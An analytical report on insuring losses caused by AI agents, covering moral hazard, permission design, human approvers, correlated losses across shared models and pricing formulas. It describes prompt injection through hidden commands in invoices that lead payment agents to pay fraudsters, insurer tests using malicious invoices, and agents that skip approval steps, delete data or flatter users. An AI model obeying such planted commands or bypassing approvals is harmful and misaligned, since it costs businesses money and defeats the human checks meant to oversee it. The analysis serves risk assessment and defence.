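Safer designs reduce either the chance of a loss or its size. The next table shows how much two such precautions save each year, before subtracting their cost and assuming the premium stays fixed.

| Precaution | Total saving | Business's saving: computer fraud | Business's saving: social engineering | Business's saving: no cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of loss | $3,000 | $125 | $2,500 | $3,000 |
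| Limit the loss to $100,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $4,750 | $5,000 |

The classification under which the business recovers the most after a loss also gives it the least reason to prevent one. Under computer fraud cover, the business bears the same $25,000 retention whether it loses $100,000 or $600,000, so capping the agent's payments saves it nothing.

A cap on the total that can go to any new account in a week would protect the business better than a cap on each payment, because an agent could quickly make many payments to the same fraudster.

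*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a "rule of two" for permissions. An agent should have no more than two of three powers: reading untrusted content, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important internal changes. The agent in claim B probably has all three, because it reads strangers' invoices, consults supplier records and sends money. The business could instead have one agent read the invoices, with no access to the bank, and pass only the payee, amount and due date to separate payment software. A command hidden in an invoice would then not reach the payment software, though a false amount still could.

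Narrow permissions also help the business show that it did not consent to a payment. But a written rule can improve the claim even if nothing enforces it. Under Beazley's form, a written ban on deleting customer data might move the loss in claim C from uninsured to covered, cutting the expected uninsured loss from $6,000 to $250 a year. If the business then enforced the ban in software and eliminated the risk, it would save its insurer $5,750 a year and itself only $250, so it has much less financial reason to enforce the ban than to write it.

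Logs do little to prevent a first loss, but they help the business prove its claim. Suppose the business has an 80% chance of proving that hidden text caused the payment if it keeps logs and a 50% chance if it doesn't, and that no other cover would pay if it failed to prove this. With computer fraud cover, the logs are then worth $1,725 a year.

The incentive to keep good records can reverse when the insurer has to prove an exclusion. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers cannot enforce an exclusion for failures of an AI provider's model without logs that trace the error. A business whose policy has that exclusion might recover more if its records were poor. Logs can also help an injured customer prove negligence. An insurer that wants good records should therefore make them a condition of cover rather than rely on the business's interest in keeping them.

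### An approver who never refuses

The insurer At-Bay (2026) says human review is valuable because a person can pause over a suspicious invoice, whereas an AI agent "just executes". It describes a fraud ring that sent retailers AI-generated pictures of damaged goods and, without breaking into anything, collected $800,000 from their instant-refund systems before anyone noticed.

Under SJ Computers' wording, a business might instead want an approver so that its social engineering cover applies. That cover requires a deceived employee, and a manager who approves every payment without reading it might count as one. This would cut the expected uninsured loss from $6,000 to $5,000 without preventing any fraud.

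The plan might fail, because an insurer could argue that a manager who read nothing was not deceived. Even if it worked, the business would still bear $500,000 of the loss. If reading the invoices properly halved the chance of fraud, it would save the business another $2,500 a year, so the low sublimit preserves much of the business's reason to check them. If having an approver instead gave the business full computer fraud cover, reading the invoices would save it only $125 a year, and a purely nominal approver would be the cheapest choice.

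An insurer can check whether the approver is reviewing the agent's proposals by asking how often the approver rejects or corrects them, which is one of the figures Trout and colleagues suggest collecting. A manager who has approved 10,000 payments and refused none may be supervising an excellent agent or may not be checking the payments. Adding a few false invoices as a test would show whether the manager is checking.

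### Removing an approver to help a claim

A voluntary parting exclusion can create the opposite incentive. Suppose the business has computer fraud cover with this exclusion and the usual social engineering cover. A manager spends $2,000 worth of time a year checking the agent's payments and stops half the frauds. If the manager misses a fraud, a person has willingly sent the money, so the exclusion applies and only the social engineering cover pays. The business's expected uninsured loss is $2,500, which brings its total cost to $4,500.

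If the business removes the manager, the chance of loss returns to 1%, but the business can argue that no person parted with the money. Suppose it has an even chance of winning that argument. If it loses, it gets no social engineering cover either, because the fraudster deceived no employee. Its expected uninsured loss is then $3,125, halfway between $250 and $6,000.

| | Manager checks payments | No manager |
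|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | $2,000 | $0 |
| Expected uninsured loss | $2,500 | $3,125 |
| Cost to the business | $4,500 | $3,125 |
| Insurer's expected payment | $500 | $2,875 |
| Cost to both | $5,000 | $6,000 |

The business saves $1,375 a year by removing a check that was worth keeping. Before legal costs, it would gain from removing it if its chance of winning was above about 26%.

Few companies are likely to plan this coldly, and a cautious one would rather have fewer frauds and a more certain payment than a lawsuit it might lose. The greater danger may come from a company that already wants to save the manager's time and then learns from its broker that the manager's approval could weaken a claim.

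The insurer can remove the incentive by charging for the difference in its expected payment, which is $2,375 higher without the manager. That is more than the business saves. The business could also replace the manager with a separate software check on new bank details. No person would then part with the money, and the check might work as well as the manager.

### Whether cyber insurance has improved security

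Most of these remedies require the insurer to know how careful its customer is, which cyber insurers have had trouble finding out. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security met with experts to discuss expanding the cyber insurance market. It hoped insurers would identify the best security measures and offer lower premiums to customers who adopted them, much as fire insurance had encouraged sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, argue that this did not happen.

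Insurers lacked data because the law did not require companies to report most attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. They relied on questionnaires to judge a customer's security. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some older accounts. Insurers could not measure care well, so most set premiums by company size and sector. In the model, such a premium doesn't fall when *x* rises, so the business has no more reason to spend on precautions than if its premium were fixed.

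In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect worse problems with AI agents. An agent that transfers money incorrectly or orders unwanted supplies leaves little public trace, and experts do not agree on which safeguards work best. Insurers will also hesitate to make intrusive checks if a competitor sells cover without them. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore want laws that require companies to report AI incidents, so that insurers and regulators can learn from them.

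Some of the evidence is more favourable to insurers. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, cite a 2024 survey in which 76% of companies had increased their security spending to apply for cover. That suggests applications change behaviour, but the figure measures spending, not attacks prevented. The paper also reports that insurers still struggle to tell safer customers from riskier ones, and that in another survey nearly a third of respondents did not know of any free risk management services in their policy.

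Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Yet WeLiveSecurity reports that 45% of new cyber claims in the first half of 2025 resulted from a remote access system without it. Companies without this protection are more likely to make claims, so the figure overstates their share of insured companies, but it does show that insurers were still covering some of them.

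A Dutch study of ransomware cases from police and an incident response firm, by Tom Meurs and other researchers, found signs of moral hazard after an attack. Among companies that paid a ransom, insured ones paid €708,105 on average and uninsured ones €133,016, according to The Record. GÉANT's *University of Twente maps decision making process for ransomware victims* reports that insurance increased payments 2.8 times, which is less than the raw gap, and that it did not make companies more likely to pay. Meurs and his colleagues suggest that victims spend more freely when somebody else is paying. Criminals may also demand more from a company they know is insured.

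The evidence that insured companies suffer fewer losses is only suggestive. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which insured companies' cyber losses grew by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy grew by 250%. They also find that in 2020, as ransomware surged, the gap in claims as a share of premiums between the best and worst quarters of large American cyber insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. They think pricing alone cannot explain such differences. But an insurer can also get good results by turning away careless companies, which doesn't make those companies any safer.

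### The case for insurers as private regulators

Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC but accepts many of these criticisms. Trout disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff mostly about whether insurers can do better with AI. In the 2026 article, Trout argues that insurers want fewer losses because this protects their profits and lets them attract customers with lower premiums. Even a crude premium can help if it rises with activity, since a company that runs more agents then pays more. This may discourage reckless expansion, but it doesn't reward a company for running the same number of agents more safely.

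Anaesthesia is probably the best historical example of insurance improving safety. After premiums for American anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, their professional society and insurers began to pool confidential claims to learn what was going wrong. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues report that experts widely consider the programme a major cause. But anaesthesia changed slowly enough for old claims to remain useful, while Trout and colleagues themselves say that data on AI agents loses its value within months.

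Agents are cheaper to test than anaesthetists or clerks. An insurer could send a copy of a company's payment agent a thousand invoices containing hidden commands and count how many it pays. The result would not predict every future attack, but it would measure the agent's weaknesses more directly than a questionnaire about the company's policies. The insurer could repeat the test whenever the company changed the agent.

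Even a rough reward for precautions could help. Trout and colleagues say that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. In the example, a computer fraud premium equal to the insurer's expected payment is $5,750, so a 25% discount is worth about $1,438. If the business can earn that discount with $1,000 of precautions, it will, because it saves the $1,438 plus $125 in expected uninsured loss. It will not spend the next $1,000 unless the discount grows. A single discount for meeting a standard would therefore produce half the care that perfect pricing would.

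At-Bay says that underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts, are starting to request records of what AI tools a company uses, what data the tools can access and who reviews their work. It adds that Armilla already offers better terms to companies with documented controls. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favours compulsory insurance over certification by firms that AI developers choose and pay, because those firms have a financial reason to be lenient. An insurer that approves an unsafe system has to pay the claims, but competition can still lead it to ask fewer questions, as happened in cyber insurance.

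Trout's theory gives limited support for relying on insurers in claims B and C. Trout expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophic accidents, which companies tend to ignore because they are unlikely, and much less for small risks. A $600,000 payment fraud is a serious but ordinary business loss. For losses of this size, making the business bear a larger share may encourage more care than an insurer's supervision would, at least until insurers can test agents reliably. In the example, raising the computer fraud retention from $25,000 to $250,000 would be enough to make the business spend its first $1,000 on precautions.

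## Pricing agent risk when cover is uncertain and losses are linked

In the examples about deployment decisions, everyone knew which losses the policy covered, and a loss at one business did not make a loss at another more likely. Neither assumption is safe for AI agents, because an insurer has to guess how courts will read its policy wording, and many of its customers may run the same model.

### From a loss to a premium

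An insurer prices a policy by multiplying how often it expects a loss by how much it expects to pay for each one. Suppose 1% of insured businesses have a loss each year, and each policy has a $25,000 retention and a $1 million limit.

| Size of loss | Share of losses | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 50% | $0 |
| $600,000 | 40% | $575,000 |
| $3 million | 10% | $1 million |

The average loss is $550,000, but the average payment is only $330,000, so the insurer expects to pay $3,300 a year for each policy. It then adds a loading for expenses, profit and risk. A simple formula for the premium is

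*P = f × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)] / (1 − m)*,

where *f* is the yearly frequency of losses, *S* the size of a loss, *D* the retention, *C* the limit, and *m* the share of the premium that goes on expenses and profit. *E* means the average over all losses. For the standard $600,000 loss with a 1% frequency, the expected payment is $5,750. If *m* is 20%, the premium is $7,188.

### The chance that a court finds cover

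If the wording is unclear, the insurer must also multiply the expected payment by *q*, the chance that a court finds the loss covered. The buyer estimates *q* for itself when deciding what the policy is worth. Suppose the business in claim B has no other cover for the loss and will pay up to 50% more than its expected recovery to avoid a ruinous year.

| Insurer's *q* | Buyer's *q* | Lowest price the insurer accepts | Highest price the buyer pays | Sale? |
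|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $7,188 | $8,625 | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | $3,594 | $4,313 | Yes |
| 70% | 40% | $5,031 | $3,450 | No |
| 30% | 80% | $2,156 | $6,900 | Yes |

Suppose an insurer and a buyer agree on how often losses happen and how large they are, but disagree on how likely a court is to find a loss covered. If the insurer puts that chance at 70% and the buyer puts it at 40%, each fears losing in court, and they cannot agree on a price. If the insurer puts it at 30% and the buyer at 80%, the sale is easy, but each expects to win, so a claim will probably end in litigation.

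Legal costs can prevent a sale even if both sides put *q* at 50%. If each would spend $75,000 disputing a claim, the insurer needs a premium of at least $4,531, but the buyer will pay at most $3,188. Wording that clearly covers the loss would make the sale possible again, at a higher price. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports RAND's conclusion that a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI losses, but disputes are more likely.

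The value of *q* can also differ between states. For claim A, suppose a tricked employee's payment has a 90% chance of counting as computer fraud in Michigan and a 20% chance in Texas, and that the insurer otherwise pays $100,000 under the social engineering cover. The expected payment is $5,275 a year in Michigan and $1,950 in Texas. If the insurer has equal numbers of customers in each state and charges them all the same price, that price must be $4,516. A Texan business that knows the case law will pay no more than $2,925, so it drops out. The price for the remaining Michigan businesses then rises to $6,594. The insurer can avoid this by setting a separate price for each state, although a company that operates in several states may not know which state's law will govern its claim.

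Selling more policies does not average out uncertainty about *q*. Suppose 10,000 businesses in one state hold the same policy and 100 of them suffer claim B in a year. If *q* is 50%, the insurer budgets $28.75 million. But if the state's highest court rules on what the clause means, that ruling applies to all 100 claims, and the insurer owes either $57.5 million or nothing. Trout and colleagues list shifts in legal doctrine among the causes of linked losses. They are referring to rulings on liability, but a ruling on coverage would have the same effect.

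### Why linked losses cost more to insure

Insurance works best when losses are independent, meaning that a loss at one business does not change the likelihood of losses at others. Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely losses move together, from 0 for unrelated losses to 1 for losses that always rise and fall together.

Let σ be the standard deviation of one policy's loss, a measure of how far it typically falls from the average. The variance of the total for *n* policies is the sum of *n* individual variances, each σ², and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average loss:

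*σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]*.

If the loss on each policy has standard deviation σ, the average loss across 10,000 uncorrelated policies has standard deviation σ/100. If the correlation ρ between each pair of losses is just 0.01, the standard deviation of the average is slightly more than σ/10, about ten times as large. Adding more policies hardly reduces it, because it never falls below σ√ρ, which here is σ/10.

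A policy with a 1% chance of paying $575,000 has a standard deviation (σ) of about $57,200. If losses are independent, the average payment across 10,000 such policies will usually be within about $570 of the expected $5,750. If losses have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of that average is about $5,750, as large as the expected payment.

Even with a correlation that small, the insurer can have a disastrous year. Suppose that in 49 years out of 50 each business has a 0.86% chance of a loss, but in the other year a flaw in a widely used model raises the chance to 8%. The long-run average is still 1%, and the correlation is about 0.01. In a normal year the insurer pays about $49 million. In the bad year it has collected $72 million in premiums and owes $460 million on 800 claims.

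To be sure of paying, the insurer needs about $388 million in reserve. If investors want an extra 8% a year for risking that money, each policy must bring in another $3,105. The premium rises to about $10,290, more than the $8,625 the buyer would pay. An insurer that also covers storms and car crashes can use the same reserve for several risks and charge less, provided those risks are unrelated. Unrelated risks may be harder to find within business insurance. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models, describes AI events that affect cyber, general liability, errors and omissions, and directors and officers cover. An insurer that sells all four could face claims under each of them at once.

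### The same model in many businesses

Claim A is close to the independent case because, although scams work on many clerks, no company can change every clerk's judgement on the same day. An AI developer can do something similar to agents by updating the model they run on. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the market for models that businesses use to build applications.

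A shared weakness is especially dangerous in claim B because a thief profits from using it quickly. Once someone finds hidden text that deceives a popular model, the same text may work at thousands of companies until the developer fixes the flaw. Researchers have demonstrated injected text that copies itself from agent to agent. The thief still has to get an invoice to each company and collect the money through bank accounts that may be frozen, which limits the number of victims. Trout and colleagues note that such attacks have so far been demonstrations, and that developers patch flaws quickly.

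In claim C, the flaw can affect every customer without a thief being involved. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew it a week later because it flattered users and reinforced delusions. A similar change could make payment agents slightly more likely to skip an approval step. Whether this caused a loss would depend on each business's permissions and on circumstances such as the badly stored token at PocketOS, so the losses would probably be scattered over time.

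Deceived agents are therefore more likely to produce many large losses in a few days, while a fault that makes agents misaligned may go unnoticed for longer. A failing agent often appears to work normally and produces plausible results, so duplicate payments could build up for months before anyone traced them to an update. Losses spread over months are still linked for a one-year policy.

Some differences between businesses reduce the correlation in both claims. Developers sell several families of models with different weaknesses, and many applications can switch to another provider. Switching helps during an outage, but not when a business has yet to notice that its agent is paying the wrong people.

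### One attack or fifty losses

Insurers apply retentions and limits to each loss or event, so the payment can depend on how many losses or events a court counts. Policies often contain an aggregation clause, which treats related losses as one loss. The table is based on the standard computer fraud cover, assuming that no yearly cap applies.

| What hidden text causes the agent to pay | Counted as one event | Counted separately |
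|---|---|---|
| Fifty payments of $20,000 | $975,000 | $0 |
| Five payments of $600,000 | $1 million | $2,875,000 |

The business wants the payments counted as one event when they are small, because each would otherwise fall below the retention, and as several events when they are large. Perry & Perry wanted separate events after its office manager made two transfers to the same fraudster.

The same question arises between an insurer and its reinsurer, the company that insures the insurer. Suppose a reinsurance contract covers the insurer's losses above $100 million from any single event. The reinsurer owes $360 million if the 800 claims in the bad year count as one event, but nothing if they count as 800 separate events, because no claim exceeds $575,000.

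Billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues observe that the traditional tests, closeness in time and place, work poorly for digital losses. An attacker's text may deceive agents in ten countries within an hour, and one faulty model version may cause mistakes that look unrelated for half a year. They suggest that policies specify which shared causes, such as a single bad dataset, make several losses count as one event. For claim B, the obvious shared cause is the same attacker using the same text. For claim C, it is the same model version, but that could combine losses with little else in common.

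### What the loss data contain

The largest recent collection of AI losses provides little evidence on any of the three claims. For a September 2026 RAND study, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI and 249 lawsuits. Misinformation and deepfakes accounted for 599 incidents (84%), and 150 lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits for everything else. Sellers (2026) says in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that businesses that deploy AI "barely register in the data yet".

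AI agents may cause more losses than the records show, because companies have little reason to publicise a duplicate payment and public databases seldom record what an incident cost. AI ranks as the second biggest risk in a survey of businesses by Allianz, a large insurer, yet it is not among the top 20 causes in insurance claims data. Allianz says this is because AI losses appear under labels such as cyber or product liability, and most insurers are not set up to track them (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*).

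Counts of lawsuits also vary with the definition. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 AI-related suits by American consumers in 2025 alone, more than three times RAND's total. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that generative AI lawsuits grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. An insurer cannot turn that growth into a frequency without knowing how much AI use grew.

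The AI insurer AIUC has tried to estimate that missing figure. From 2023 to 2025, its incident index roughly doubled each year while its usage index grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues, who published the estimate, warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions. The incident index also combines many kinds of harm, and the worst incidents appear to be getting more severe.

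### Pricing from records of what agents do

Without claims data, an insurer could look at the agents' own records. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing each task from its trace, the log of the agent's messages and actions. It would limit insurance to agents with a fixed type of task and limited permissions, because records from an agent that may do anything are not comparable.

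Their method scores every action on whether it can be undone, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent is, when in the task it occurs, and how well the logs could show that the agent caused the harm. The score for whether an action can be undone multiplies the rest, so merely reading a file scores zero. A formula combines the task's average score with its most dangerous actions and converts the result into a chance of failure. The insurer then brings in the value of the customer's assets and the policy's retention and limit. The premium is

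*P = (1 + θ)E[L] + λCVaR₉₅(L)*,

where *L* is the loss the insurer would pay, θ is an ordinary loading, and *CVaR₉₅* is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The weight λ sets how much the insurer charges for those cases.

In one worked example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then changes a company's live database without a trial run. Six of its ten actions only read files, and nearly all the risk comes from the change to the database. Xu and colleagues estimate a 22.1% chance of failure and a resulting loss of $29,200, so the expected loss is $6,453. Adding an ordinary loading of 5%, the tail loading and a $50 fee gives a premium of $12,324. A sensible business would not pay 42% of the possible loss to insure one task, so the price is more useful as a signal to stop the agent and test the change on a copy first.

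Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real records of coding agents. In the simulation, charging every user of a product the same price produced an average pricing error of about $17,700, which the method reduced to $569. The flat price had overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 a task and subsidised some financial customers by up to $55,000. On the real records, better pricing alone did not change the average of the worst 5% of losses, but using the scores to decide when to intervene cut it by 72%. This meant reviewing 18.8% of tasks, compared with 51.3% when a panel of AI models chose which ones to review.

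The $569 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulator generated each task's actions from a hidden chance of failure, and the method then had to recover the expected loss from those actions. The researchers also used rules to assign dollar losses to the real records, because no insurer has paid claims on them. Two experts reviewed 300 of the labels and left 295 unchanged, which supports the rules' logic but not the dollar amounts. In a separate test on 5,000 real coding records, the score achieved an AUC of 0.637, so it would rate a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss.

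Xu and colleagues accept that their results can be used to compare pricing methods, but not to set final prices. They also find that accurate prices do not keep an insurer solvent. In their simulation, the tail loading (with λ set at 1) raised the share of cases in which premiums covered claims and costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the policy.

### A blueprint by people who would use it

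*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 blueprint by Trout and colleagues, argues that insurers could offer large companies limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they pool incident data, agree on wording and standards, and test agents repeatedly. It has 37 listed authors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim. Trout and three others work at AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents tied to an audit against its own standard. Other authors come from the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, and Moody's Analytics, which sells risk models. The rest include people at Anthropic, OpenAI, RAND and several universities.

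Many of the authors' employers would profit from a larger market, though that doesn't make the plan wrong. The advice to reward companies that pass regular audits against a standard suits AIUC particularly well.

The blueprint's pricing formula multiplies the severity of a loss by its probability and by exposure (how much the customer uses AI). It then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk of linked losses, and divides by one minus the profit margin. Insurers would estimate severity from past incidents and deliberate attempts to break the agent. They would estimate probability from tests under realistic conditions until they have enough claims data. AI providers could report usage, much as a device in a lorry reports mileage.

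Suppose a payment agent obeys hidden commands in two of 1,000 malicious test invoices, and a business receives five malicious invoices a year. The chance of a loss is then about 1% a year, which again gives an expected payment of $5,750. The insurer would still have to estimate the number of malicious invoices from other evidence.

Linked losses are harder to reduce to a multiplier. In the example with one bad year in fifty, the cost of holding the reserve would multiply the expected payment by about 1.5. But that factor depends on the insurer's other policies as well as the customer's agent, so two insurers could reasonably quote different prices for the same risk.

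Neither proposal includes *q*. Xu and colleagues reduce the expected payment if the logs might not show that the agent caused the loss, but a court can accept the logs and still decide that the policy doesn't apply. The blueprint proposes removing the uncertainty by having industry bodies publish standard definitions and regulators set a date for ending silent AI cover. Until that happens, an insurer using either formula on an older policy would still have to estimate how a court would interpret the policy.

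### Can insurers price this as they priced cyber?

The case for private insurance rests partly on precedent. Cyber insurers also began with little data and faced the risk that a failure at one cloud provider could affect many of their customers, but they now collect about $16 billion a year in premiums. Nuclear insurers had even less experience in the 1970s, yet their estimate of one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation proved roughly right. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

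Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent than its premium income suggests. Trout and colleagues report that insurers pass about half of cyber premiums on to reinsurers, and that insured businesses recover only 28% of their losses in an average breach. Private insurance for AI agents might develop in the same way, leaving businesses to bear most of their losses.

The opposing argument is that insurance depends on losses being independent, and shared models break that assumption. Leung and colleagues regard the concentration of AI models among a few providers as the only truly new limit on what insurers can cover. They quote Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who also co-wrote the blueprint, as saying that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one company but can't readily price a provider's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

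Trout and colleagues largely accept this for the worst disasters. They expect private insurers to offer some cover for catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion and almost none beyond that, and they think governments would have to bear most of the cost above that level. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in. The blueprint argues that governments will end up paying for an AI catastrophe anyway, so they should agree the terms beforehand. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that the leading AI companies own an insurer that would enforce safety standards and review incidents. Dattani also works at AIUC.

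Claims B and C are far from that threshold. About 87,000 businesses would have to claim $575,000 each for the same event before insurers owed $50 billion. The bad year in the example, with 800 claims, would cost $460 million. That could ruin a small insurer, but reinsurers could absorb it. The case for a public backstop is much stronger for an attack on critical infrastructure than for stolen payments or deleted records.

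For ordinary agent losses, the greater danger is that insurers will exclude the linked part to make the risk manageable. Trout and colleagues recommend, for now, excluding losses from failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations and defects. An insurer could apply such a clause to claim C whenever the agent's bad decision came from the model rather than from how the business set up the agent. It might try to apply the clause to claim B too, since the inability to distinguish instructions from data is also a weakness of the model. A business could then buy a policy advertised as covering AI agents and find that it excludes the most likely causes of agent failure.
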